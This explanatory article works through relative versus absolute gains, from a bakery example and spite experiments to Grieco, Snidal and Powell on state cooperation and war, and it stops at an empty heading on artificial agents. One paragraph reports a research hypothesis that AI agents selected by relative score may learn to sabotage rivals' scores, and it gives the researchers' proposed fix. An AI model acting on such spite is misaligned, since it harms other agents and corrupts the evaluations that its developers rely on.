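# Relative gains and absolute gains: when agents give up growth to get ahead of rivals

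## What relative and absolute gains are, and when hurting a rival is worth the cost

An absolute gain is the change in what an agent itself has, regardless of what happens to others. A relative gain is the change in its position compared with its rivals. The agent can be a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. The two gains usually go together, since an agent that gains more tends to pull ahead. They conflict when the deal that benefits an agent most benefits its rival almost as much, and the agent then has to decide how much a lead is worth to it. Political scientists, including Joseph Grieco on the realist side, have long debated whether states reject cooperation that would benefit them because a partner would benefit more. Snidal (1991) wrote of political "competitions where winning is more important than doing well" in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*.

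Suppose two bakeries on the same street each make a yearly profit of $100,000. The owner of one must choose between two joint ventures with the other. A shared advertising campaign would raise her profit to $150,000 and her neighbour's to $145,000. A shared delivery van, which suits her business better than his, would raise hers to $140,000 and his to $115,000. The campaign gives her the larger absolute gain, $50,000 rather than $40,000, but the van puts her further ahead of him, by $25,000 rather than $5,000. Choosing the van over the campaign would cost her $10,000 and him $30,000.

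How much further ahead the van puts her depends on the measure. Her lead in profit, x − y, is 25 with the van and 5 with the campaign. Her share of the street's profit, x/(x + y), is 54.9% with the van and 50.8% with the campaign. She ranks first either way, so an owner who cared only about being the top bakery would have no reason to give up the 10 in profit.

### The price of hurting a rival

Write x for the agent's own payoff and y for the rival's. The simplest way to put a concern for the difference into a formula is

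U = x − r·y

where U, the agent's utility, is the number it tries to make as large as possible, and r, the relative weight, is how much it dislikes one unit of the rival's payoff, in units of its own. At r = 0 the agent is indifferent to the rival. At r = 1 it cares only about the gap. A negative r is goodwill.

Now let the agent give up c in order to take d away from the rival. Its utility becomes (x − c) − r(y − d), which is the old utility minus c plus r·d. It accepts when

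c < r·d

For the baker, c is 10 and d is 30, so she picks the van if her r is above one third. With r = 0.2, she values her neighbour's loss of 30 at 6, which is less than c, so she takes the campaign. With r = 0.5, she values it at 15, which is more than c, so she takes the van. The condition doesn't include x or y, so an agent of this kind will give up the same amount to do the same damage whether she is rich or poor, ahead or behind.

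An agent that maximises its share behaves differently. Its share goes up exactly when the ratio of its holdings to the rival's goes up, that is, when (x − c)/(y − d) is greater than x/y. Multiplying out and cancelling the common term leaves d·x > c·y, or

c/x < d/y

The agent accepts whenever it loses a smaller fraction of its holdings than the rival does. If the agent has x and the rival has y, the agent will give up anything less than x/y per unit of damage, so a larger agent will give up more to do the same damage. For example, if one firm has 200 and another has 100, the large firm will give up anything under 20 to destroy 10 of the small firm's holdings, while the small firm will give up anything under 5 to destroy 10 of the large firm's.

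The same act can also improve a firm's position by one measure and worsen it by another. If the large firm pays 15 to destroy 10, its share rises from 66.7% to 67.3% but its lead falls from 100 to 95. A share-maximiser would accept that trade, while an agent with r = 1 would refuse it.

The amount an agent will give up to hurt a rival varies most erratically when the agent cares only about rank. An agent with 95 facing a rival with 100 will give up nothing to do 4 damage, because the rival would still be ahead. To do 90 damage, it will give up almost 85, because it would then have a little over 10 and the rival would have 10. Real agents presumably also want more for its own sake, and some theorists model this mix of concerns. Poulshock's model of power, for example, uses an exponent, alpha, to set the balance between relative and absolute power.

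### Zero-sum games and the prisoner's dilemma

In a zero-sum game, such as two people splitting a dollar, one side's gain always equals the other's loss. The political science blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025) argues that states bargaining over anything important enough to fight about are always playing a zero-sum game, because no division gives both of them a bigger piece. That is right about dividing a fixed thing, but the bakers are also choosing between totals, because the campaign adds 95 to the street's profits and the van adds 55.

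Their preferences make the situation zero-sum only if both have r = 1. Her utility is then x − y and his is y − x, so the two add up to zero under any deal. More generally, when both have the same r, their utilities add up to (1 − r)(x + y). At r = 0.5, their combined utility therefore rises by only half of any joint gain.

The prisoner's dilemma is a different game, though people often confuse the two. Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both do worse than if they had cooperated. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, two prisoners decide separately whether to confess. If we read the payoffs in the blog post as years in prison, two silent prisoners serve one year each and two confessing prisoners serve five each. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing is better whether the other prisoner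 stays silent (zero years instead of one) or confesses (five instead of ten). So both confess and serve five years each, when they could have served one each by staying silent.

This is a dilemma because the players fail to collect a joint gain. If both prisoners have r = 1, they care only about the gap between their sentences, and the joint gain disappears. The gap is zero whether both stay silent or both confess, so they have no reason to regret serving five years each.

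### Why standing can matter

Two agents can have the same r for quite different reasons, and the reasons matter because they respond to different remedies.

Some people have an intrinsic concern for standing, meaning that they want to be ahead for its own sake. A collector, for example, may prize a print more because others wanted it and could not get it. Imas, Madarász and Sarsons (2025), in *Jealousy of Trade*, measured this taste by asking people to bid for a print made for the study, under rules that might stop one, two or all three of the other participants from buying it. They classed anyone whose bid rose with the number shut out as having a preference for exclusion. They then asked 1,500 Americans about a 15% tariff that would raise the respondents' own prices. People with the preference were 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Among other respondents, who were also told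 that the targeted country would find another buyer and not be harmed, the two groups did not differ significantly. Respondents gave up no money by supporting a tariff in a survey, so the result shows their attitude, not what they would pay to act on it. Still, a general liking for tariffs is unlikely to explain the pattern, since it depends on somebody else losing. In the study's model, a single shopper is too small to affect what foreigners consume, so she keeps buying imports as before, and her taste for exclusion affects only the policies she favours.

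A lead can also give an agent power over others. At a house auction, a bidder with 400,000 dollars can be outbid by someone with 410,000, and a raise for everyone in the room changes the price of the house without changing who gets it. Similarly, when two neighbours are in a lawsuit over a fence, the one who can pay a lawyer for longer can force a settlement. This concern with being ahead is instrumental because the agent wants a lead to protect or increase what it will have later. Imas and colleagues distinguish it from dominance, which a person can enjoy without being able to affect what the other does. An instrumental r also changes with circumstances. The blog post on absolute and relative gains cites the political scientist Robert Powell's point that how much states worry about relative gains depends on their security environment, which makes r something to explain rather than a fixed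 trait of states.

Sometimes the rules reward rank. A student whose teacher grades on a curve gains by hiding the library's only copy of the textbook, even if the time spent hiding it means she learns a little less. She has this incentive even if she doesn't dislike her classmates. If the teacher switches to a fixed pass mark, she no longer has a reason to hide the book and may well lend it out.

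Selection can favour hurting rivals even among agents that want nothing. Suppose a gardener saves seed each year only from the tallest plant in each bed. A plant that spends some of its growth on broad leaves will be shorter than it could have been, but if its shade stunts its neighbours even more, its seed will fill the bed next spring. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton worry about a similar effect in machine learning. If developers keep whichever AI agent scores highest in its group, an agent can improve its chance of being kept by lowering the others' scores. Training might then leave it with a lasting wish to harm others for its own sake, even though that wish arose only because harming them helped it compete. They offer this as a hypothesis and suggest selecting agents by absolute performance instead.

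### Telling dominance from envy, fairness and retaliation

Spite, in its plainest sense, is accepting a loss in order to impose one on someone else. Macé and colleagues reserve the word for agents that want the harm for its own sake, but it is easier to use it for the act and consider the motive separately, because several motives lead to the same act. An envious person dislikes a rival's payoff when she is behind, but may not want a larger lead once she is ahead. A fair-minded person wants to close the gap no matter who is ahead, and a wronged person wants to retaliate.

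Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of experiments, sort people by giving them two weights on the other person's payoff, one for when they are behind and one for when they are ahead. Turned into values of r, their types look like this:

| Type | r when behind | r when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | zero | zero |
| Competitive or spiteful | positive | positive |
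| Inequality-averse | positive | negative |
| Altruistic | negative | negative |

Competitive and inequality-averse people behave alike as long as they are behind. Only the right-hand column separates them. This matters in practice because inequality aversion is the commoner of the two: in the broad population samples that Fehr and Charness collect, between 23% and 68% of people are inequality-averse and between 8% and 14% are envious or spiteful in both positions. They also report a meta-analysis of 41 articles that estimates the average weights. Their formula gives the other's payoff a weight w and one's own payoff 1 − w, so r equals −w/(1 − w). The averages, −0.533 when behind and 0.326 when ahead, come to an r of about 0.35 and −0.48. A participant with those weights would give up 35 cents to take a dollar from someone richer, and 48 cents to hand a dollar to someone poorer. (The formula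 for envy and guilt that much of this work relies on belongs with the experiments themselves.)

To account for retaliation, Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, add a third number, a shift in the weight that applies once the other player has misbehaved. Much of the earlier evidence came from ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers, and theorists read this as dislike of inequality. Charness and Rabin object that the person rejecting has just been insulted, and the only harm she can do also narrows the gap, so the game cannot distinguish dislike of inequality from anger. In 29 games designed to separate such motives, with 467 participants, few people gave up money to reduce the payoff of someone who had more. Harmful choices were more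 frequent where they widened the gap than where they narrowed it, though Charness and Rabin concede that other differences between the games could explain this.

Animal studies have the same problem. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) contrast chimpanzees with capuchin monkeys. The chimpanzees mostly took away a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them, which Watson, Morgan and colleagues call punishment. The capuchins did so whenever the partner had more food, regardless of how it got the food, which they call spite. "Spite" is a loose label here, because seeing a partner with more food is just what would provoke envy.

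The cleanest test for avoiding these confusions is whether an agent will give up some of its own gains to widen the gap when it is already ahead, has not been provoked, and cannot profit later. An agent that is ahead has nothing to envy, and one that cared about fairness would want a smaller gap. The lack of provocation rules out retaliation, and the lack of any later profit rules out power, prizes and deterrence as motives. The test must also require a sacrifice, because people will press a button out of boredom if they lose nothing by it.

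Watson and colleagues came close to running it. Their 346 online participants earned points in a first game, then made one anonymous decision about a partner who could not respond. They did not know that the partner was a computer program. Each point a participant spent could add three points to the partner's score or remove three. By the rule c < r·d, anyone who paid to remove points had an r above one third. Only 8.38% did so, while 66.47% paid to add points. The researchers had expected between 10% and 40% based on earlier experiments, and they suspect that many of those experiments inflated the figure by letting people only destroy points or do nothing. Even 8% may be too high, because only 9 of the 16 spiteful participants who later answered a question about what they had done described it correctly. The others may have been embarrassed or confused. Envy also remains a possible motive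 for some of the spiteful participants, because the experiment did not ensure that they were ahead when they chose.

An agent that wants to reduce what others gain together can be mistaken for one that wants to dominate. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) models an outsider whose payoff is the amount by which two players' combined total falls short of what cooperation would have given them. This adversary does not care which player is ahead and is not trying to beat either of them. Observers can distinguish the two motives by looking at whom an agent will give up some of its own payoff to hurt. An agent that wants a lead will target the rival it measures itself against, while Hirota's adversary is equally satisfied whoever bears the loss.

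An agent that passes the test wants to be ahead as an end in itself. An agent that fails may still care a great deal about standing for instrumental reasons, which the test excludes by design. States and firms can hardly ever be tested this way, because they nearly always have a future in which a lead might be useful. For example, a supermarket that sells milk below cost until the corner shop closes is ahead, unprovoked and paying to widen the gap, but it may only be doing so in order to raise the price later.

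## Grieco and Snidal: states that care about the gap

States, unlike firms, have no authority above them to enforce a promise or stop an attack. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, though the term doesn't imply disorder. Realists, who put anarchy at the centre of world politics, argue that it makes states wary of deals that enrich their partners. Kenneth Waltz gave the standard version of this argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). An insecure state has to ask "Who will gain more?", because a partner that takes two thirds of the gain may use it to damage or destroy the state that took one third. Waltz's state cares about the gap only for the sake of its security, and would not mind a richer neighbour if it could be sure that the neighbour would never attack.

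Institutionalists accept much of this picture but draw a more hopeful conclusion. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) asked how countries could keep coordinating their economic policies once no single power dominated the world economy. Like realists, he assumed that states are self-interested, but he argued that they can still cooperate where their interests overlap and institutions help them. On this view, the main obstacle is that each member of an agreement is tempted to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Institutions can make cheating easier to detect and have the same states negotiate repeatedly, so a state that cheats risks losing the benefits of future cooperation.

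Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that this misread the realist argument. Even if perfect monitoring ended the fear of cheating, a state might still refuse a treaty because its partner would gain more from it. Keohane had expected worries about relative gains to block cooperation only where states pursue "positional goods" such as status, and Charles Lipson, another institutionalist, expected them only in security matters. Grieco thought they affected all dealings between states, including trade.

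Grieco held that all states fear that others will pull ahead, but only some want a lead themselves. He called states "defensive positionalists". Other scholars had described realist states as seeking the highest possible rank or the largest possible lead, and John Mearsheimer, a later realist, does attribute a similar aim to great powers. In terms of the weights that experimenters use, a defensive positionalist has a positive r when it is behind and an r of zero when it is ahead. Envy has the same pattern, but the motive Grieco described is fear.

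### Grieco's utility function

To put this into a formula, Grieco gave a state's utility two terms, one for its own payoff and one for the gap:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. Grieco took k to be above zero even between allies. He compared k to a number in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races that measures how strongly one state believes it must match another's new weapons.

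Multiplying out gives U = (1 + k)V − kW. Dividing everything by 1 + k doesn't change which deals the state prefers, and it leaves the familiar x − r·y, with

r = k/(1 + k)

A k of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an r of one third, a k of 1 to an r of one half, and a k of 9 to an r of 0.9. r stays below 1 however large k grows, so a state of this kind always sees some value in a deal that enriches both sides equally.

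Suppose a deal would give state A 2 and state B 5, and without it both get nothing. The deal is worth 2 − 5r to A, so A refuses once r exceeds 0.4. This is the rule c < r·d again, where c = 2 is what A gives up by refusing and d = 5 is what B loses.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, noticed that Grieco's function is milder than his prose. Grieco had written that a state will stay out of an arrangement if it believes its partners will gain more, even if this means giving up large absolute gains. In Lieshout's example, a state expects to gain 25 from a deal and its partner 60. With a k of 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so it signs even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout concludes that the function misrepresents realism. It seems at least as likely that Grieco overstated the case in his prose, because a state that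 refuses whenever its partner gains more has an r of 1, which is hard to believe of Canada dealing with the United States.

Lieshout's other, more damaging complaint is that Grieco's rule leaves out what will happen if the state refuses the deal. A country facing invasion will join an ally that stands to gain far more from the alliance, because the alternative is destruction. State A should therefore compare the deal with its prospects without it, which may be much worse than zero.

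In the formula, a lead of 3 adds as much to utility as a deficit of 3 takes away, but a defensive positionalist minds only the deficit. To describe such a state accurately, we would have to drop the gap term whenever V is larger than W.

### Side payments, and what European bargaining can prove

If B badly wants a deal, it can get A to agree by giving A some of its own gain. A transfer of s raises A's utility by (1 + r)s, because A has more and B has less. At r = 0.5, the deal that gives 2 to A and 5 to B is worth −0.5 to A. A transfer of s = 1/3 raises that to zero, and A accepts the deal if the transfer is any larger.

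Grieco collected cases of this kind. Special subsidies helped draw Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System, an exchange-rate arrangement of the late 1970s. Sweden helped attract Norway to a proposed Nordic economic union in 1968–70 by offering most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely support Norwegian industrial projects. Grieco also cited studies suggesting that an earlier plan for European monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were carrying too much of the burden while West Germany took too much of the gain.

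These cases are consistent with Grieco's theory, but they are equally consistent with r being zero. A government that cares only about its own income will also protest that its partner is getting too much, because protesting may win it a larger share. When a government accepts a deal because its partner adds a subsidy, we can't tell whether it was persuaded by its own higher payoff or its partner's lower one. Better evidence would be a state that rejected a deal it expected to profit from, even though it expected no better offer, or one that asked for its partner's gain to be cut and wanted nothing for itself.

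Grieco at least chose a hard test for realism. He proposed studying economic relations among rich Western countries, where institutionalists most expect cooperation, rather than arms talks between East and West, which would have been an easy test. He began a study of the trade codes negotiated in the Tokyo Round of the 1970s. It seems that evidence could help settle the dispute, although the blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that it can't, because the two camps disagree about which preferences to assume. A state that refused the deal of 2 and 5, with nothing else on offer, would be behaving as if its r were above 0.4, and one that accepted it would not.

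### How a shared interest becomes a prisoner's dilemma

Snidal agreed with the realists about a world of two states. There, he found, concern about relative gains does impede cooperation, and it gives a good reason for treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. The effect is easiest to see in a game that doesn't begin as one. Two neighbours each decide whether to keep a border open to trade (cooperate) or close it (defect), and each receives:

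| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 2 |

If both care only about their own payoffs, a state that expects its partner to cooperate does best by cooperating too. The one danger is mistrust, since a state that expects its partner to defect will defect as well. Now subtract r times the partner's payoff from each entry:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
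|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 − 4r | 1 − 3r |
| **Defect** | 3 − r | 2 − 2r |

Defecting on a cooperator lowers the defector's absolute payoff by 1 and the victim's by 3, so a state prefers to defect on a cooperator once r is above one third. Against a defector, it prefers to defect at any positive r. Above one third, then, each state defects whatever the other does. As long as r is below 1, both would still prefer mutual cooperation, worth 4 − 4r, to mutual defection, worth 2 − 2r, so the states' concern about the gap alone creates a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 1 the game becomes zero-sum. Both get zero if they make the same choice, and otherwise the defector gets 2 and the cooperator −2.

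A true defensive positionalist would never reach this point. Since it gets no extra satisfaction from a lead, defecting on a cooperator is worth 3 and cooperating is worth 4, however large k is. But cooperating with a defector is now worth 1 − 2k, so the state needs more confidence in its partner as k rises. It should cooperate if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to do the same when k = 0, and at least 75% likely when k = 1. Such a state is harder to reassure, but reassurance still works on it, whereas a state that also enjoys leads will exploit even a partner it trusts completely.

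Snidal added that the pursuit of relative gains matters much less when the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Repeated play shows the difference. Suppose that the two states play every year, that each stops cooperating permanently once the other defects, and that a payoff next year is worth a fraction w of the same payoff now. In the border game at r = 0.5, a defector gets 2.5 this year instead of 2, and then 1 instead of 2 in every later year. Cooperation survives if w is at least one third. If the 4 and the 3 are swapped, the game is a prisoner's dilemma from the start, and cooperation requires a w of at least 0.5 when r is zero and at least 0.8 when r is 0.5. So the institutionalists' remedy for cheating, repeated interaction, can still work on states that care about the gap, but those states have to be much more patient.

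### More than two states

Snidal's main objection to the realists was based on the number of states. He found that relative-gains concerns have less effect as the number of competitors grows, and the world has nearly 200 states.

A refused the deal that gives it 2 and B 5 once its r passed 0.4. If A and B are instead two of five equally important states, and A compares itself with the average of the other four, it accepts the deal at every r up to 1. B gains 5 and the other three gain nothing, so the average is 1.25 and the deal is worth 2 − 1.25r to A, which is still 0.75 at r = 1. With three states, A would refuse when r is above 0.8, but with four or more it never refuses in this range. In the five-state case, the deal puts A behind B but ahead of C, D and E, so refusing would protect A's position against B but give up its lead over the other three.

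Refusing to cooperate holds a rival back only if the rival can't easily find another partner. If B can sign the same deal with C, B still gets 5, C gets the 2 that A would have received, and A gets nothing. A should then accept the deal even if B is the only state it worries about, because 2 − 5r is always greater than −5r.

*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) continued the argument. Grieco charged that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of confronting it. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof intended to show that relative gains hinder cooperation less as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco objected to.

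The averaging in the five-state example is questionable. It divides a fixed amount of worry among all of A's rivals, so each added bystander reduces the weight A gives to B's gain. If A disliked each state's gain separately, at the same r, bystanders that gained nothing would make no difference, and A would refuse whenever r exceeded 0.4, however many states there were. Waltz's argument favours counting gains separately, because a single strong neighbour can destroy a state. Averaging is more reasonable if C, D and E would come to A's aid, since A's safety then depends on its standing among all of them.

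### When extra states make little difference

Snidal conceded that relative gains may shape cooperation when a few states are far more central than the rest. Let q be the share of A's attention that goes to B, so that the deal is worth 2 − 5qr. A accepts the deal at every r up to 1 only if q is at most 0.4. Among five equal states, q is 0.25. But a government that gives its main rival 80% of its attention, as the United States perhaps did with the Soviet Union in 1960, refuses once r passes 0.5, even with a hundred or so other states in the world.

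Alliances can also undo the effect of having more states. If the five states form two blocs, and each state treats a gain for any member of a bloc as a gain for the whole bloc, a deal between the blocs is again a deal between two players, and A refuses it when r is above 0.4. Within a bloc, A may welcome B's gain because it strengthens their side, which makes r negative.

The effect of unequal size is harder to judge. If B is much larger than C, D and E, A has good reason to watch it, and this raises q. But Lieshout argues that sensitivity to gaps falls as the difference in power between two states grows, because the stronger state has little to fear from the weaker one's gains and the weaker one is anxious to avoid a conflict. He writes utility as a mix of a state's own payoff and the gap, λx + (1 − λ)(x − y), which simplifies to x − (1 − λ)y, so his 1 − λ is r. He expects r to be highest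 between states that are similar in power and close to each other geographically or politically. In support, he quotes Kenneth Organski's observation that wars have come in periods when power was balanced and peace in periods when one side was clearly stronger. This observation is about war, so it only indirectly supports a claim about who signs trade deals.

Mosher (2003) makes the most direct challenge to the many-state result in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*. He argues that the result rests on two inaccurate assumptions, because states compare percentage growth rather than amounts, and new states now appear when old ones break up. To see how the two points work together, suppose A and B have 100 each, so that the deal of 2 and 5 means growth of 2% and 5%. B then splits into two states of 50, and A signs a deal half the size with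 one of them, gaining 1 while its partner gains 2.5. A grows by 1%, its partner by 5% and the other new state by nothing, so the other two grow by 2.5% on average. The deal is worth 1 − 2.5r to A, which still refuses it when r is above 0.4. If A compared amounts, the others' average gain would be 1.25, and A would refuse only when r is above 0.8.

Mosher concludes only that concern about relative gains can continue to inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states rises. But this conclusion yields predictions about real changes in the number of states, such as the break-up of the Soviet Union and, in the other direction, the merging of states in the European Union.

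### Answering a rival's gain by arming

So far r has been fixed, and A could only sign or refuse. Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, points out that a state can also sign and then arm. If B spends a tenth of its gain of 5 on weapons, A can match that with 0.5 of its own gain of 2 and still be 1.5 better off than without the deal. Trade leaves A worse off only if B spends more than 2 of its 5 (40%) on weapons. If B spends just a tenth, it would have to gain over ten times as much as A before A had reason to refuse. Morrow therefore expects relative gains to block trade only if the split is very unequal or states spend a large fraction of the proceeds on their armed forces. His argument is weaker where a government fears for its industries as well as its military security, as American officials did in their dealings with Japan in the 1980s.

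The 40% in this example equals the r at which A refused the original deal, because r can be read as the share of B's gain that A must spend on defence. Read this way, the formula is what economists call a reduced form, which summarises the consequences of a later stage that the model leaves out. In *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), Powell grants that Grieco's function may be a reduced form, but doubts that Grieco saw it that way, since Grieco seemed to hold that every state's utility must contain a term for relative gains. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Powell instead derives the concern with relative gains from the constraints that states face.

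## Powell: why an agent that wants only growth may still refuse it

Powell dropped Grieco's term for the gap from the state's utility function. The states in his *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* care only about what they end up with, so their r is zero, yet under some conditions they turn down deals that would enrich them. Whether they do depends mainly on whether a partner could profit from using its new wealth in a war.

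The states first decide whether to cooperate, for example by lowering tariffs. Whatever each gains makes it stronger, and each then decides whether to attack. Both sides lose something in a war, so a state attacks only if it expects to take more than it will lose by fighting. If cooperating would make an attack on it worthwhile, a state may be better off refusing and staying poorer but safe. If war is too destructive for anyone to attack, its partner's gains can't hurt it, and it should cooperate however far behind it falls.

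The threat of war also weakens the institutionalists' remedy for cheating, which is repeated dealings, because a victim can retaliate only if it survives. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that a prisoner's dilemma in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Over three rounds, each prisoner serves three years if both stay silent and fifteen if both confess. Silence therefore saves each of them twelve years, but a prisoner can't benefit from that if his partner has him killed after the first round.

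### What a war would cost

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate Powell's reasoning. States A and B hold 10 each, and a deal would raise A to 12 and B to 16. Either can then start a war. The winner takes everything, and each side pays the cost of war, c, whether it wins or loses. (This c is not the sacrifice in the earlier rule c < r·d.) Each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its holdings, so a state twice as rich as its enemy is four times as likely to win.

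Without the deal, a side that attacks has an even chance of winning 20. War is therefore worth 10 − c to each side, less than the 10 it already has, so neither attacks.

With the deal, B's chance of winning is

16² / (12² + 16²) = 256/400 = 0.64

The prize is now 28, so B expects 0.64 × 28 − c = 17.92 − c from war. B already has 16, so it attacks if c is below 1.92. A expects 10.08 − c from the same war and would never start it.

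| Cost of war, c | War is worth to B | B attacks? | Deal is worth to A | A signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17.87 | yes | 10.03 | yes |
| 1.5 | 16.42 | yes | 8.58 | no |
| 3 | 14.92 | no | 12 | yes |

A and B are level before the deal, but A refuses it at c = 1.5 because signing would put A dangerously behind. By refusing, A gives up a gain of 2 and denies B a gain of 6. At c = 3, A has the same preferences but signs the same deal and keeps its 12.

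In the top row, A signs even though it knows that B will attack, because a 36% chance of winning 28 is worth slightly more on average than the 10 it has now. A government facing a 64% chance of destruction would hardly reason that way, so in practice we should expect refusal at very low costs too.

In later work on bargaining, Powell (1996) found that the probability of war depends on how far the existing division of benefits differs from the division that states expect force to bring. In the example, the deal leaves B with 57% of the wealth, and war would bring it 64% on average. On a total of 28, that difference is the 1.92. If each side's chance of winning were proportional to its holdings instead of their squares, war would bring B an average of 57%, which it already had, so it would never attack, however little war cost. With cubes, B would expect 70% and attack at any c below 3.69,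 so A would refuse even at c = 3. A's decision therefore depends on how much a lead in wealth improves a state's odds as well as on the cost of war.

The example makes A's fears look more justified than such fears often are. It counts all of B's wealth as military strength, but Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* points out that states have to choose between spending on things like schools and on weapons. The example also assumes that B will attack for any profit at all. At c = 1.5 the profit is only 0.42, and B might hold back because it thinks attacking is wrong or because its voters would object. The deal is worth 12 to A if B holds back and 8.58 if B attacks, so A should refuse only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 58%.

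### How a more even split rescues the deal

Suppose c is 1.5 and B gives A half a unit of its gain, so that A has 12.5 and B has 15.5. War is now worth 15.47 to B, slightly less than the 15.5 it already has, so B leaves A alone. Both are much better off than they were with 10. A split of 13 and 15 would be safe at any c above 0.99, and an equal split would be safe at any positive c.

In Grieco's account, a side payment compensates a state for falling behind. Here it also removes the partner's reason to attack, and cutting B's gain can do that even if A gets nothing extra. If the deal gives A 12 and B 15, war is worth only 14.96 to B, so B stays at peace. A therefore accepts this deal, but it rejects one that gives A 12 and B 16. A government that asks only for its partner's gain to be cut seems to have a positive r, but A would make the same request even though its r is zero.

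No single value of r can reproduce A's choices. Refusing a gain of 2 because B would gain 6 implies an r above one third. But at the same c of 1.5, A would accept a deal that left A with 10.5 and B with 12.5, because B's lead would be too small for B to gain by attacking. Accepting a gain of 0.5 when B gains 2.5 implies an r below one fifth. Grieco's function might summarise a model like this one, but a fixed r would do so poorly, because it counts every unit of B's gain against a deal, while A objects only to a gain large enough to bring on an attack.

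B has to give A the half unit as the deal takes effect. If B collects its 16 first and promises to hand over the half unit later, attacking will then be worth 16.42 to B, while keeping the promise would leave it with 15.5. A knows this and won't believe the promise. Powell (2004) traced the costly coups, secessionist civil wars and wars between states in several theorists' models to a common problem. The parties have limited resources, can't commit themselves to future transfers, and face a rapidly shifting strategic environment.

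A also can't buy safety by paying B, since the payment would make B stronger. If A hands over 1, leaving A with 11 and B with 17, B will attack whenever c is below 2.74, rather than only when it is below 1.92. Beviá and Corchón (2009) studied transfers in a model of war between two fully informed countries that can't make binding agreements. They found that a transfer can often prevent war, usually with the rich country paying the poor one. Transfers fail when inequality is very large or the cost of war is low enough.

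### Wanting a lead for what it brings

A's concern for standing is instrumental and, here, defensive, but the same motive can also make a state predatory. Suppose A and B have settled on 13 and 15 with c at 1.5, so B stays at peace. B then finds a way to destroy 4 of A's holdings by giving up 0.5 of its own. That would leave them with 9 and 14.5, and war would be worth 15.46 to B, more than the 15 it has now. B therefore carries out the sabotage and attacks.

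Like the supermarket that undercuts the corner shop, B may look as if it has a taste for dominance, but an agent with that taste would act differently when the cost of war, c, rises. At c = 3, war after the sabotage would be worth only 13.96 to B, so B keeps its 15 and leaves A alone. An agent that enjoyed its lead for its own sake, with r above one eighth, would sabotage A at either value of c, since it would be giving up 0.5 to destroy 4.

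For the same reason, outsiders can weaken an instrumental concern for relative gains without changing what anyone wants. Fortifications and reliable allies increase an attacker's losses, and arms limits make wealth less useful in war. These measures would not reduce an intrinsic concern for standing.

The United States restricted exports to the Soviet Union long after both had nuclear arsenals. If conquest were the only danger, nuclear-armed states would hardly worry about each other's growth, because war between them would be so destructive. The restrictions suggest that either governments misjudge the danger or falling behind can hurt a state in other ways.

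### Grieco's reply and Powell's answer

In a 1993 debate, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

A later model, in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), suggests what one of them might be. Two states choose how much to arm, and their arms affect how they settle disputes as well as who would win a war. Suppose A and B also share a fishing ground worth 20 and divide it according to their chances in a war. Without the deal, they are evenly matched, so A gets 10 from the fishing ground and has 20 in all. With the deal, A has 12 but gets only 7.2 from the fishing ground, for a total of 19.2. A therefore refuses the deal even at c = 3, when B would not attack.

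Fearon's model also complicates Morrow's suggestion that a state can sign a deal and then arm itself against the consequences. A state that arms to deter an attack has to keep paying for the weapons, which makes the status quo less valuable to it and fighting relatively more attractive. Its rival then needs more arms to deter it, and paying for those makes fighting more attractive to the rival too.

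Powell replied to Grieco by discussing the merits of different assumptions about preferences and constraints. His *Anarchy in international relations theory* draws a related distinction, between preferences over outcomes and preferences over actions. A prefers the outcome in which it has 12 and peace to the one in which it has 10, but it refuses to sign because of what it expects B to do next. The distinction matters when a player's best action depends on what another player does. Powell suggests that scholars may confuse the two kinds of preference because they so often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Defecting is always best in a single round of that game, so knowing which outcomes a player prefers is enough to know what it will do.

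The fishing ground fits Powell's approach because it is another constraint, and A still has an r of zero. Treating the rivalry as a constraint lets the theory predict when states will worry about relative gains, but an inventive theorist can find a constraint to explain almost any refusal. To test the approach, researchers would need to estimate the losses a war would bring, and how far wealth improves a state's odds of winning, before seeing whether the state signs. They would also need to allow for leaders who simply enjoy being ahead, a motive that Powell's model leaves out.

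In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) used the security argument to predict that fears about security would not lead states to reject economic cooperation after the Cold War. With several major powers and shifting alliances, refusing to trade would rarely make a state safer, and the countries that threatened each other most were unlikely to gain very unequally from trade. He added that economic conflict can itself make a rival more dangerous. This effect is missing from the example with A and B, where B is no more hostile after A turns it down. If a refusal angers B enough to make it attack, A may be safer signing an unequal deal.

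### Artificial agents and the pursuit of power

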